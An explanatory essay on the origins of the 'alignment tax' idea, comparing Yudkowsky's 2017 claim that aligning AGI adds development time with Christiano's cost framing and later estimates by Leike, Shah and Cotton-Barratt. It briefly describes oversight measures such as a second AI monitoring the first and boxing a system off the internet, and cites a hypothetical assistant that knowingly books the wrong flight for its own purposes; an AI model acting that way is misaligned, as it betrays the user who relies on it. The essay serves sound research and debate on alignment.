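# How the claim that aligning AI takes longer became the idea of an alignment tax

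## Yudkowsky's 2017 claim that aligning an AI takes longer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work that people can do. Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users want. A project can put nearly all its effort into what a system is able to do and very little into what the system tries to do. This raises the question of how much more time and money a project needs if it does the alignment work than if it skips it. The answer matters most when several developers are working toward AGI at once, because one that skips the work may get there first.

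Two researchers shaped the early discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI (2016) said its purpose was to do basic research on AI systems smarter than humans, so that people could design them to fit human interests. Paul Christiano was a researcher at OpenAI when the discussion began. He later led its language model alignment team and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). Yudkowsky's claim came first and concerns only time, while the term "alignment tax", which Christiano later popularized, covers every extra cost of an aligned system.

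Yudkowsky (2017) made the claim on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where he wrote at length about alignment. Articles there could include a proposition for readers to vote on. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, posted on 22 February, presented one and argued for it. His one-sentence summary was that alignment foreseeably involves extra code and extra testing, and rules out some of the fastest ways of doing things, so it takes longer.

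The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, the view that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. A very intelligent system could in principle pursue almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips, so someone has to do the work of giving it good ones. Yudkowsky was writing for people who accepted this but doubted that the work would add much time. He also assumed that alignment is necessary and not trivial. Anyone who thinks it is easy to write down a decision rule fit for an all-powerful AI would reject that assumption.

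### The thesis and its threshold

The proposition on Arbital compares two projects with similar computing power and the same ideas about how to make AI capable. The responsible project hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and it produces an aligned advanced AI. The reckless project cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned "unlimited superintelligence", an AI far beyond human ability with no restrictions built into it. Yudkowsky claims that in the ordinary case the responsible project needs more serial time than the reckless one, by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less.

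If the reckless project takes *T* years, the careful project takes at least *T* + min(*T*/2, 2) years. The minimum extra time is half of *T* when *T* is four or less, and two years when *T* is greater.

| Reckless project takes | Extra time the thesis requires | Extra time as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 2 years | 20% |
| 20 years | 2 years | 10% |

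So the thesis is considerably weaker for long projects than the 50% figure suggests. Later in the article, Yudkowsky drops the two-year alternative and restates the claim as at least 50% more time. He also asks, rhetorically, whether a project manager could deliver a deep and highly reliable feature in only 10% more time than a project that left it out. For a reckless project of twenty years, 10% more time is two years, so the formal proposition would be true. The restatement and the proposition agree only for projects of four years or less.

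Yudkowsky's claim concerns serial time, meaning time on the calendar, so work that a second team can do in parallel does not count, however expensive it is. His bar for success is low, since a project with a 70% chance of failure would still qualify as careful. In *AGI Ruin*, a later essay, he also sets a low bar, counting alignment as solved if anybody survives, and he adds that he is not calling anything impossible in principle. His 2017 claim is therefore about the delay needed for a modest level of safety, and a developer who wanted a 95% chance of success should expect a longer delay than he describes.

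The careful project may also stop at an AI with limited powers, while the reckless one builds an unlimited one. Having less to build should help the careful project, but Yudkowsky thinks it loses more than it gains from this limit, because a reckless project can let its AI improve itself and gain abilities without the programmers having to work for them.

Yudkowsky assumes that both projects have the same discoveries about capabilities, but he doesn't say how much alignment research other people have finished before the projects start. If somebody has already published a good alignment method, the careful project has less left to do, so the thesis could be true in one year and false ten years later.

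### The outside view: other demanding projects

To take the outside view of a project is to set its particulars aside and ask how long similar projects have taken. Yudkowsky lists six demands, any one of which he says normally adds at least 50% to development time:

- safety of any kind;
- robust behaviour in new situations that nobody can test in advance and that come only once;
- robust behaviour under strong forces;
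- reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure;
- resilience against strong optimization, meaning a search so powerful that it drives the system into states its designers never considered;
- conformity to complicated details of what the user wants.

In a side comment on Arbital, he adds that a project facing two or more of these would need extraordinary luck to keep the added time below 50%. As he describes it, a project to build an aligned AGI faces all six.

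His examples come mostly from engineering. A space probe needs far more checking than a repairable machine because nobody can fix it after launch. He writes that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, using several rounds of review and an approval process for every element. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, had to keep their code smaller than that of the larger Linux projects, and he guesses that approving each element added much more than 50% to the time. He also mentions encryption, hospital equipment, nuclear power and surgery. Surgeons, he suggests, surely take longer over a human patient than they would over a large plant if killing it one time in ten were acceptable.

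These are analogies, and most of the numbers attached to them are his own estimates. The NASA figure measures money per line of code, while the thesis is about time. If five reviewers read the same module in the same week, the cost per line rises steeply but the work takes hardly any longer, so a hundredfold cost could go with a delay of almost any size. The comparison between the simplest rocket and the simplest airplane involves two different kinds of machine, while the thesis compares safe and unsafe versions of the same kind. OpenBSD is the closest match, since its developers and the Linux developers were building the same sort of product under different standards, but the figure for it is a guess.

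The examples also all come from fields where safety is known to be expensive. Yudkowsky chose them because of the list of six demands. He thinks the first AI more capable than its makers will meet conditions that no test could reproduce, and that one failure may be final. Readers who agree have good reason to accept the comparison with rockets and space probes, but those who expect developers to build AGI through many small releases, each with time to correct the last, have much less.

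The comparisons are more persuasive about how delay arises than about how long it lasts. Safe systems need extra modules, properties that hold throughout the system, and many small additions scattered through it. Builders have to go back and forth with a system for longer to make it match a complicated target. Changes go through more people before approval, and tests of both the parts and the whole are longer and deeper. The careful team also has to turn down fast, easy solutions that it could have used if it "didn't need to worry about the rocket exploding". None of these causes is specific to AI, and it would be strange if an AGI project escaped them all.

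Yudkowsky also points out that problems in AI have often been harder than people expected. He cites the story that early researchers gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer job. He grants that an advanced AGI might solve such narrow problems through its general ability, but argues that, because of orthogonality, it would not solve alignment that way. He concludes that alignment remains a separate AI problem and that people should expect to underestimate it.

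This track record is real and more relevant than rockets are, but it applies to both projects. Suppose the reckless project expects to take two years and the careful one expects to need three more months for alignment. If everybody is too optimistic by a factor of four, the true figures are eight years and one year, and the ratio between them is the same. The percentage would be larger only if people underestimated alignment by a larger factor than capabilities. General optimism does support Yudkowsky's two-year alternative, because that is an absolute amount. In the same example, a factor of eight would turn three months into two years, and the proposition would be true.

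Later language models give people reason to question part of this step. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that learning to recognize ordinary facts about the world does not teach an AI to recognize concepts that depend on human values. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, follows instructions and keeps within moral limits fairly well, and *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now think value alignment is easier than they did. If a model learns moral concepts from the same training as everything else, some of the work he listed as separate takes little extra time. The harder part of his case, about systems more capable than people in situations nobody has tested, would remain.

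### The inside view: precautions in every part

Yudkowsky's inside view argues from the details of the project itself, using an analogy to bridges. Engineers can build things that work without fully understanding them, but usually by making them much stronger than necessary, and some Roman bridges are still standing after two thousand years. It takes good engineering to build a bridge that "just barely" stays up. A team rushing to build an aligned AGI will lack that understanding. It will not know in advance which part will fail, just as NASA's managers did not single out the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. So the team has to strengthen everything, even though only a few parts will turn out to need it.

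He has in mind what he calls a Task AGI, an AGI that carries out limited tasks for its operators. The precautions he lists on Arbital include these:

- The AI may optimize only small pieces of itself, ones that are fairly safe and that nobody vitally needs to understand. Programmers have to build by hand what a reckless project would get from self-improvement.
- Giving the AI real values, as opposed to a reward button or training in obedience, means additional components.
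- The team builds tools for seeing into the system and monitoring it, possibly including a second AI, trained on different data, that inspects the first.
- At points where the team has to trust the system, it cannot simply put in a huge neural network, because nobody could see how the network reached its results.
- Each new optimization technique needs reworking to fit the safety rules, and everyone has to examine it.
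- The team cannot rent computers from Amazon, since it does not trust an outside company with the code and wants to keep the AI away from the internet.
- Major actions go through a human, who then sets the pace.
- Before the AI acts, its operators question it at length about what it expects to happen, while other programmers slow it down to read its internal reasoning.
- The team stops everything at the first sign of something it does not understand, where a reckless team would try patches until the system seemed to run.

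Yudkowsky does not insist on this particular list. He argues that anyone with a concrete plan for alignment will have a list of some kind, and that one of the items will take 500% more work than expected. This is a reasonable point, and it makes his conclusion less dependent on his own ideas about design, though not independent of them. Much of the list presupposes an AI that partly rewrites itself and that programmers assemble from components they can specify and inspect one at a time. If developers instead train one large network and shape its behaviour by further training, several of the items have no obvious counterpart, and others, such as reading the AI's internal reasoning, become research problems of unknown length.

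The items also burden a project in different ways. Having a human approve major actions takes time, as does the long questioning before deployment. Refusing to rent computers costs money, and takes time only if the team cannot buy enough machines of its own. The limit on self-improvement reduces capability, which the programmers may or may not recover by working longer. Yudkowsky counts all of this as delay, which is fair if the careful project must reach a fixed level of ability before it can stop.

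### The appeal to planning optimism

Yudkowsky is openly puzzled that anybody disagrees, and he considers where their thinking might be going wrong. He argues that people who feel good about a project should still allow for difficulties they cannot yet see, without waiting for proof of a particular delay. He suspects that his questioners are mistaking a question about a software schedule for a gloomy story about the future. He also recalls an experiment in which students gave nearly identical answers when asked for a best case and an average case, while the real outcome was usually slightly worse than their worst case.

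The experiment is evidence about students' forecasts. As an argument for the thesis, it has the same weakness as the history of AI, because the managers of the reckless project make optimistic forecasts too. It does work against one kind of opponent, someone who has imagined the alignment work going smoothly and treated that as the normal case. Yudkowsky writes that alignment could be "easy in theory" and still take 50% more time in practice, if the system has to get an easy property right the first time it runs in conditions that nobody could fully test. In a closing aside, he asks what experienced software manager would believe that making a partly superhuman intelligence safe takes only 1.5 times as long as cutting all the corners.

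### Christiano's objection: why 100% and not 1%?

The best-developed doubt about the size of the delay comes from a discussion under an online post by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI. The post explained why Christiano and MIRI disagreed about whether researchers could align "messy" AI, which comes from large-scale training rather than a worked-out theory of intelligence. It is older than Yudkowsky's article. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter*, sent on 16 February, refers to an earlier post on the reasons for the disagreement, almost certainly Taylor's. The comments under her post are harder to date. Yudkowsky does not name the people he was answering, and there is no good reason to read either Christiano's comments or Yudkowsky's article as a reply to the other.

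Wei Dai, an independent thinker and regular participant in these debates, said he was more pessimistic than either side. He doubted both Christiano's hope of building aligned AI that could match unaligned AI using the same mainstream techniques, and MIRI's hope of building aligned AI that could beat it. He argued that an aligned AI would be more complex, which would make it harder to design, code, maintain and secure. An AI with a human controller at its core, or with a complicated process for working out what humans value, gives an attacker more to target than one that just makes paperclips. Each later revision of the design would also risk losing the earlier version's alignment. He expected efficient aligned AI to take much more time and other resources for many "messy" reasons, though he did not expect anyone to prove it impossible.

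This is close to Yudkowsky's view that aligning an AI takes longer because many ordinary burdens add up. Wei Dai did not estimate their total size.

Christiano answered that he accepted that alignment would take extra work. He was looking for a general recipe that would turn the products of a capabilities research programme (its hardware, models and training methods) into an aligned AI about as good as whatever the programme would otherwise have produced. At first he described the extra work as a fixed amount, whatever the size of the programme. When Wei Dai pressed him for a precise statement and said that no such recipe could exist, Christiano withdrew the fixed amount as too strong a requirement and asked instead for an amount of work that is "sublinear" in the effort behind the programme.

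Most of the disagreement is over whether the extra work grows linearly or sublinearly with the size of the project. If it grows linearly, it stays a fixed share of the whole, and a project ten times as large needs ten times as much alignment work. If it grows sublinearly, the share shrinks as the project grows. For illustration, if the extra work equalled the square root of the project's size in person-years, a project of 100 person-years would need 10 more, or 10%, and a project of 10,000 person-years would need 100 more, or 1%.

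Another participant agreed with Wei Dai and wrote that he had been trying to convince people of strong trade-offs between safety and performance. Christiano asked him for the arguments. Christiano accepted that solving the problem takes some additional work, and pointed out that he and others were already spending time on it. He asked how much: "1000% more work? 10%? 0.1%?" He did not see why the answer should obviously be near 100% rather than near 1%. He thought both positions were quite plausible, but he had not seen strong arguments for linear overhead and guessed that the overhead was sublinear.

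Christiano also drew a distinction that counts against the comparison with rockets and space probes, though he was not discussing them. He wrote that safety in the usual sense obviously reduces performance. But alignment researchers worry about a special failure, in which a system ends up controlling a large share of the world's resources, and he thought it less obvious that preventing this one failure has to reduce performance much. An AI may make many ordinary mistakes and still be aligned. If he is right, NASA's code, which is so expensive because it must be almost perfectly reliable, is the wrong model for alignment. Yudkowsky would probably object on the basis of his fifth demand, because a powerful optimizer may find the one unusual path on which its good behaviour breaks down, and its builders would then need high reliability at exactly that point.

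Christiano had no finished recipe. One hard case was an AI that translates by building a model of how humans judge translations and then searching for the text the model scores highest. He could not see how to make an aligned version that did equally well, and he thought the obstacle might be insurmountable, though earlier obstacles had also looked that way and later seemed manageable. Wei Dai pointed out that even if two techniques each had a recipe that added little overhead, a developer might combine them into something that neither recipe covers. Christiano proposed working on one technique, then the other, then the combination, but he conceded that this had little chance of success without new ideas.

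Yudkowsky's and Christiano's figures conflict less than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky's proposition requires a delay of 50% for reckless projects of up to four years and a delay of two years for longer ones, so beyond four years the required delay is a shrinking share of the project. For a reckless project of twenty years it is 10%, which is among the overheads Christiano was ready to consider, provided that 10% more work means 10% more time. An overhead of 1% would satisfy the proposition only if the reckless project lasted at least two centuries. The conflict is also sharp for short projects, where the proposition requires the full 50%.

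Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether alignment work has to be done again in every part of the system. Yudkowsky describes alignment as a feature that "impacts every aspect" of the project, and such work grows with the project. Christiano hopes for a method that developers can apply to whatever the capabilities researchers hand over, and most of the work on such a method happens once. Orthogonality does not settle the disagreement, because it implies that someone must supply the goals but not how much work that takes. The participant who had sided with Wei Dai also noted this, though he expected it to take a lot of work because nobody yet knew how to do it or had clear criteria for success. Neither side had measurements in 2017. Yudkowsky's mechanisms make a delay of some length very likely, but his figure of 50% rests on analogy and on his judgment of how projects go. The wider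 dispute also stayed unsettled. The summary of a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as still messy and not yet precise.

In the same comment, Christiano asked about a second cost, which Yudkowsky's proposition doesn't cover. An aligned system might be more expensive to run, by 1000% or by 0.1%. A project could finish on the same day as a reckless rival and still lose because its system cost more to run.

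## Christiano's alignment tax and what it changed

Christiano included running costs in a standard he set for alignment methods in an essay of 6 February 2017, sixteen days before Yudkowsky's article appeared on Arbital. He wanted a method to be secure, scalable and competitive. A secure method works even in the worst case, a scalable one keeps working as the underlying learning becomes much more powerful, and a competitive one adds little or no cost compared with building an unaligned system.

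Christiano wrote that a developer can easily avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much the developer gives up. Ideally, an aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. Its developers would need no extra engineering for each field of use and little extra data or computing power, and they could use any techniques they liked.

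### The shrinking share

Christiano also gave a more precise test, which he also gave Wei Dai. He would count a method as a success if its additional costs, including both alignment research and the extra expense of running an aligned system, were sublinear. This means that the share of a developer's total spending on a system that goes to alignment must shrink towards zero as systems become more powerful.

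The figures below are invented. They show what three imaginary methods would cost, in millions of dollars, for systems of increasing size.

| Total spending | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 (40%) | 1 (10%) | 1.5 (15%) |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) | 6 (6%) |
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 51 (5.1%) |
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) | 501 (5.01%) |

Suppose these patterns continue. Method A passes, because its share halves with every tenfold increase in spending, even though the sum keeps growing. Method B always takes 10% and fails. Method C also fails, because it costs one million plus 5% of the total, so its share falls but never below 5%.

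The test concerns the trend, so a method can pass it and still have a high alignment tax when it is needed. Method A has a higher tax than method C in every row of the table but the last. If the first dangerous AI were built at the stage shown in one of the early rows, its developers would be better off with C, which Christiano's test rejects. His broader ideal, an aligned system as good as any other, does not have this problem.

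He had two main reasons for asking so much. One was that people can easily tell whether a method might be competitive, but struggle to tell how far an uncompetitive method will fall behind. If a method forbids developers to use some technique, it will clearly put them at a disadvantage, but how large a disadvantage depends on how important the technique becomes, which nobody knows in advance. Christiano thought that researchers who accept a moderate disadvantage are likely to conclude, wrongly, that things will probably be fine.

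His other reason was that a developer who adopts an uncompetitive method alone will fall behind. By default, whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems. Developers could, for example, avoid superhuman AI that nobody can supervise by stopping at human-level performance. Christiano objected that this would give up a great deal of value and last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to hold back. Regulation could in principle enforce such restraint, but he expected that to be hard within one country and harder between countries.

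These reasons for wanting a competitive method don't show that one exists. One reader objected that the requirements looked very hard to meet and might not be necessary, so researchers could spend years on them without succeeding or proving success impossible. Christiano knew the requirements might be impossible to meet. He had seen no fundamental obstacle so far, and he thought that if there was one, understanding it would help people plan for a future without a fully satisfying solution.

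He also accepted that society would be able and willing to give up some efficiency for alignment. The requirement that the share shrink therefore looks stricter than necessary, since a permanent 5% loss of efficiency would fail it but might still be acceptable. It works better as a target for researchers than as the point beyond which alignment becomes hopeless.

### The 2019 talk

Christiano called this sacrifice a "tax" in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), a talk he gave at EA Global San Francisco 2019, an effective altruism conference. Some references date the talk to 2020 because its transcript is dated 3 April 2020.

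The talk is about intent alignment, which by Christiano's 2018 definition means that an AI is *trying* to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date may well be aligned. If it knows which flight its user wants and books another for its own purposes, it is misaligned, however competent it is. Christiano suggested that intent alignment might be the least people should want from an AI.

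Christiano admitted that the definition was imprecise, since it is unclear what counts as an AI's intention. The objective developers trained it on is a poor guide. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but it would be wrong to conclude that this is what humans are trying to achieve. The tax is imprecise for the same reason, because nobody can say exactly how much more an aligned system requires without being able to tell which systems are aligned.

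Christiano posted the talk's main slide in *AI alignment landscape* (2019) to show where intent alignment fits into the larger task of "making AI go well" and where his own research fits into intent alignment. The slide is a tree whose three main branches are making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its impacts. Coping with impacts is largely a matter of policy and governance, and it remains necessary even if every AI is trying to do what its operator wants.

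The alignment tax belongs to the middle branch. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* quotes a passage from the talk in which Christiano explains why a developer might compromise on alignment. He says there may be some tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what the developer wants and having one that is competent or intelligent. The tax is meant to capture that gap, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary's own definition is narrower, covering only a loss of AI capabilities. It also refers to human ethics and morality, whereas Christiano refers to what an operator wants.

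The tax can in principle be any size. LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes the two extremes and says the truth probably lies somewhere between them. If there is no tax, aligning a system loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. If the tax is total, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so people must either use unaligned AI or do without AI.

### What the tax leaves out

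Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, discussed the slide in his newsletter. In *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, Shah (2019) noted that the tax applies only to alignment, not to competence. The slide showed no tax on coping with impacts either, but he put this down to lack of space and expected that branch to need extra work too.

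Shah broadly agreed with the arrangement. He hoped that an AI with the right motivation would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so the general reliability of its abilities would matter less. On this view, the alignment tax excludes the cost of ordinary reliability, such as what NASA spends on nearly bug-free code.

The distinction is hard to make in practice. Shah added that developers may still need verification, tools for seeing inside a system, and adversarial training (training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail) to make sure that the alignment itself holds up. A developer who runs one set of tests to catch both careless errors and bad motives has no obvious way to tell how much of the work went to each.

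Containment raises a similar problem. In his 2018 definition, Christiano treated alignment as one way to deal with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's, which is to prevent the difference from arising. He explicitly excluded methods such as putting the AI in a very secure box. Several of Yudkowsky's precautions are of that kind, including keeping the AI off the internet and refusing to run it on rented computers. They lengthen the careful project and so count towards Yudkowsky's delay, but strictly speaking they fall outside Christiano's tax. So although the tax includes more than added development time, it applies to fewer precautions.

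Many people use the term more loosely. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry gives "safety tax" as another name, and anyone who takes that name literally will probably count containment and general reliability as well. Two people who agree about how hard alignment is may therefore estimate the tax differently because they count different work.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano's slide divides the alignment branch in two. People can find ways to pay the tax, or they can reduce it.

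Paying the alignment tax means getting developers to accept it. Advocates can persuade individual companies, get policymakers to care about the problem, or help negotiate agreements under which several developers pay together. None of this reduces the tax. Shah pointed out that better coordination often also helps people cope with AI's impacts. His example was the debate over whether OpenAI should publish GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The debate gave researchers a chance to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and to coordinate on when not to release a model.

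Reducing the tax is technical work, and Christiano described two ways to do it. One is to advance kinds of AI that are easy to align. A developer might build AI from models and inference methods that people understand, so that the system acts on beliefs they can read, or might search through opaque systems for one that performs well. Someone who thinks the understandable kind is easier to align can lower the tax by improving that kind of AI. Christiano said that many academics hold a view like this, and that it describes MIRI's outlook.

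Work on alignable algorithms reduces the tax only if it progresses faster than work on the leading alternative. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best opaque system scores 100 on some useful set of tasks and the best understandable one scores 60, a gap of 40 points. If researchers raise the understandable system to 90 while the opaque one stays at 100, the gap falls to 10. If the opaque system reaches 150 in the same period, the gap grows to 60.

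The other way is to find alignable versions of the algorithms that developers already use. This avoids the race between two kinds of AI, because the researcher starts from whichever kind is ahead. It is also the general recipe that Christiano had described to Wei Dai, with the same risk that some algorithms have no alignable version.

Lower on the slide, Christiano split this work by type of algorithm (learning, planning and deduction) and concentrated on learning. He divided the learning problem into outer alignment, finding a training objective that rewards the intended behaviour, and inner alignment, making sure the trained system robustly pursues that objective. Outer alignment is easier when a human teacher can demonstrate or judge the behaviour, and much harder when the system is meant to do better than any teacher.

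Christiano's 2017 essay gives an example of the harder case. Developers could train an AI to produce city plans that sound good to people, which would give it roughly human judgment. To train one with better judgment than any human planner, they might have to build its proposals, at a cost of billions of dollars, and tell it which ones worked. A developer who only wants impressive plans can skip this, so the extra expense is a tax on developers who want plans that really are good. Christiano's own research aimed to reduce that tax by combining people and AI systems into better teachers.

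Shah was less sure that the slide would suit other types of AI. He thought its upper levels might work less well for the risks from powerful deductive algorithms, depending on how those algorithms became powerful.

The two halves of the alignment branch affect each other. If the tax is lower, developers need less persuasion and weaker agreements are enough, while developers who will accept a higher tax can use methods whose tax researchers have not yet lowered. Christiano already implied this in his essay when he wrote that a higher cost makes coordination harder and that researchers should try to make it as easy as possible.

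### Who thought of it

Wiktionary's editors trace the first recorded use of "alignment tax" to Christiano's talk and write that he attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. Others have since repeated that the idea was Yudkowsky's and that Christiano popularized the term. There is only weak evidence that the tax comes from the 2017 article on Arbital, though that is a natural conclusion to draw from these accounts.

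Wiktionary quotes Christiano as saying he likes "this notion of an 'alignment tax'", which sounds as if he is taking up an existing phrase. The quoted words do not mention Yudkowsky or Arbital, but the quotation omits something right after the term, where a credit could easily have appeared. Even if Wiktionary's editors are right about the credit to Yudkowsky, they do not link it to a particular article. The word "tax" does not appear in the Arbital article, and Yudkowsky might have used the phrase in conversation or in other writing.

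The link to that article seems to come largely from reference pages. The EA Forum's entry on "alignment tax" lists it as further reading, but cites only Christiano's talk and Shah's later summary for the distinction between paying the tax and reducing it. LessWrong's entry began as a copy of the EA Forum's. Being listed as further reading shows that the article is relevant, but doesn't establish that the term came from it.

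The dates also make it unlikely that Christiano simply took the idea from Yudkowsky. Before Yudkowsky's article appeared, Christiano was already asking how much people must sacrifice for alignment and including running costs in the answer. He may well owe the phrase to Yudkowsky, but he applied it to a way of counting he already used.

### Four differences

| | Development-time thesis | Alignment tax |
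|---|---|---|
| What it compares | A careful project and a reckless one | An aligned system and an unaligned alternative |
| Unit | Serial time | Any cost, including time, computing power and lost performance |
| Size | At least 50% or two years, whichever is less | None asserted |
| What follows for research | Expect a delay and plan for it | Find ways to pay the cost or reduce it |

Yudkowsky compares two groups of people at work. He repeated his threshold in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a later dialogue about computer security. In a passage that *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* quotes, one character applies it to a novel project and a less cautious one with the same "tools, insights, people, and resources", and calls it a very optimistic lower bound. One group may still end up with a limited AI and the other with an unlimited one.

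Christiano compares the products, but his unaligned baseline can be either the same algorithm without the alignment work or, as in his 2017 ideal, the best AI anyone could build by any means. Suppose researchers align one algorithm with no loss in performance, while a rival algorithm that nobody can align performs 20% better. The alignment tax is zero if the aligned system is compared with its own unaligned version, but substantial if it is compared with the rival. A developer worried about competitors needs the comparison with the rival.

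Someone can accept Christiano's accounting and reject Yudkowsky's thesis because only the thesis requires the delay to be a certain size. Suppose a reckless project takes four years, and an aligned version of its system takes two months longer and costs 5% more to run. The thesis requires a delay of two years, so it is false in this case, but there is still an alignment tax of two months plus the extra running cost. Developing an AGI could show that the thesis is wrong, but it could not show the tax to be wrong in the same way, because the tax is a quantity that can be zero.

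Even if the thesis is false, running costs alone can make the alignment tax prohibitive. Conversely, a careful project might finish three years later than a reckless one, with a system that works as well and costs no more to run. In that case the thesis is true and the whole tax is the delay.

For a research manager, Yudkowsky's claim is mostly a warning about schedules. It gives a reason to start early and to distrust any plan in which alignment takes only a few extra weeks, but it doesn't identify a specific burden to reduce. Christiano's accounting gives technical researchers something to reduce and people in governance a separate job. It also creates a temptation to be generous about what counts as aligned, since that is the easiest way to report a low tax, but even a method that requires nothing extra doesn't reduce the tax if the system still tries to do the wrong thing.

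## Counting the tax in time, compute and lost performance

Measuring the total alignment tax requires putting its different parts on a common scale. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, took a step towards this in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the drop in a model's ability on some task that results from aligning it. The development tax is the staff effort, compute and money that go into aligning a model. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time a developer needs to align a trained model well enough to release it.

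### Lost performance as extra compute

Researchers usually report the performance tax as a lower score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A loss of three points is hard to compare with a sum of money, so Leike proposed converting it into extra compute. If an aligned model needs T% more compute at the time of use to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%.

One way to spend the extra compute is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model produces *n* answers and the developer keeps the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 to match the unaligned model uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%. Leike also considers a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and puts its tax at 4 × 10% = 40%. That figure includes the first answer, which the unaligned model also produces. Over 100 tasks, the aligned model produces 90 + 40 = 130 answers and the unaligned one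 produces 100, so the tax is 30%.

Lost performance can be converted into compute only where more compute can recover it. If a model always refuses a request, sampling it four times produces four refusals. Best-of-*n* also needs a person or a program to pick the best answer, and Leike's percentages don't include that work. Checking a sum takes little work, but choosing between four legal briefs may take more than writing them.

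### Staff, money and months

Leike's estimates of the other two taxes come from OpenAI's early language models. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback to follow instructions. He guessed that developing it cost roughly 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of this work did not depend on the size of the model, so he thought a model ten times larger would have taken about the same effort. That percentage would then shrink as models grow, as Christiano hoped, although Leike added that developers have reason to spend more on aligning a more expensive model.

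A high percentage tax can still add little to the total cost of developing AI. Leike imagines AI systems doing the alignment research for the next generation of AI, at 1% of what that generation costs to develop. If aligning these research systems makes them eleven times as expensive to run, a tax of 1,000%, the research still costs only 11% of the next generation's development cost. He warns that this calculation fails if each generation passes a higher performance tax on to the next.

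For GPT-3, collecting human examples and comparisons, training on them and evaluating the result took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code. He did not expect the shorter time to last, because developers would need different techniques once models did work that people struggle to judge. He said the infrastructure for one of these techniques, AI-assisted evaluation, was still unfinished.

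A developer with no interest in safety would have done much of the same training anyway, because it made GPT-3 far more useful to customers. So neither the nine months nor the three months is a delay relative to such a developer.

### Turning a higher price into a delay

A higher running cost does have an equivalent in time, because AI of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Suppose the cost of an ability falls *g*-fold each year, and an aligned system with that ability costs *k* times as much to run as an unaligned one. After *t* years the aligned system costs *k*/*g*^*t* times what the unaligned one costs today. The two are equal when *g*^*t* = *k*, so the aligned system lags by

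*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate *g* in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. The price fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

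| Running cost of the aligned system | Lag if costs fall 4.7-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 days |
| Twice as high | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Ten times as high | 18 months | 11 months | 6 months |

The right-hand column may overstate how fast costs fall for new abilities, which are what a developer at the frontier sells. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability, so part of the early fall in price would come from profit margins rather than costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a lower estimate of 3.23-fold a year for AIME 2024, a mathematics exam. At that rate, a doubling of cost is equivalent to about seven months.

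At 13-fold a year, a two-year lag is equivalent to a 169-fold increase in running cost. By this measure, even a very inefficient aligned system is only months behind.

The formula gives the date when the aligned system becomes as cheap as its rival is now. The system may be released before then, because a developer with enough money can pay double and release at once. More seriously, the formula leaves out research that money cannot speed up. If a team has to see the result of one experiment before it can design the next, a larger budget may not bring the last result any closer. The formula also cannot be used if nobody knows how to align a system at any price, because there is then no value for *k*.

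### A tax that changes with capability

A developer may face a high tax at one stage and almost none at another, but these calculations treat the tax as a single number. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the required tax as a function of how capable a technology has become. He measures investment in capability and in safety in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months, and the tax at each level of capability is the ratio of safety investment to capability investment.

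Some problems are "once-and-done". Engineers solved noisy signals with error-correcting codes, which take few resources to apply. If a safety solution costs $100 million to find and nothing to apply, the tax is 50% when developers have spent $200 million on capability and 1% when they have spent $10 billion. Other problems, such as computer security, are ongoing. New computing infrastructure keeps creating openings for attackers, so security spending has to keep rising with it, and the tax may never fall. Many problems are a mixture. Even error-correcting codes, for example, make every transmission slightly less efficient.

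The function can therefore represent both a one-off effort and a permanent share of resources. Cotton-Barratt expects it usually to peak partway through a technology's development. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine measures. In between, developers need both those measures and research that is still unfinished. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to commit the resources, and that the long-run level matters least.

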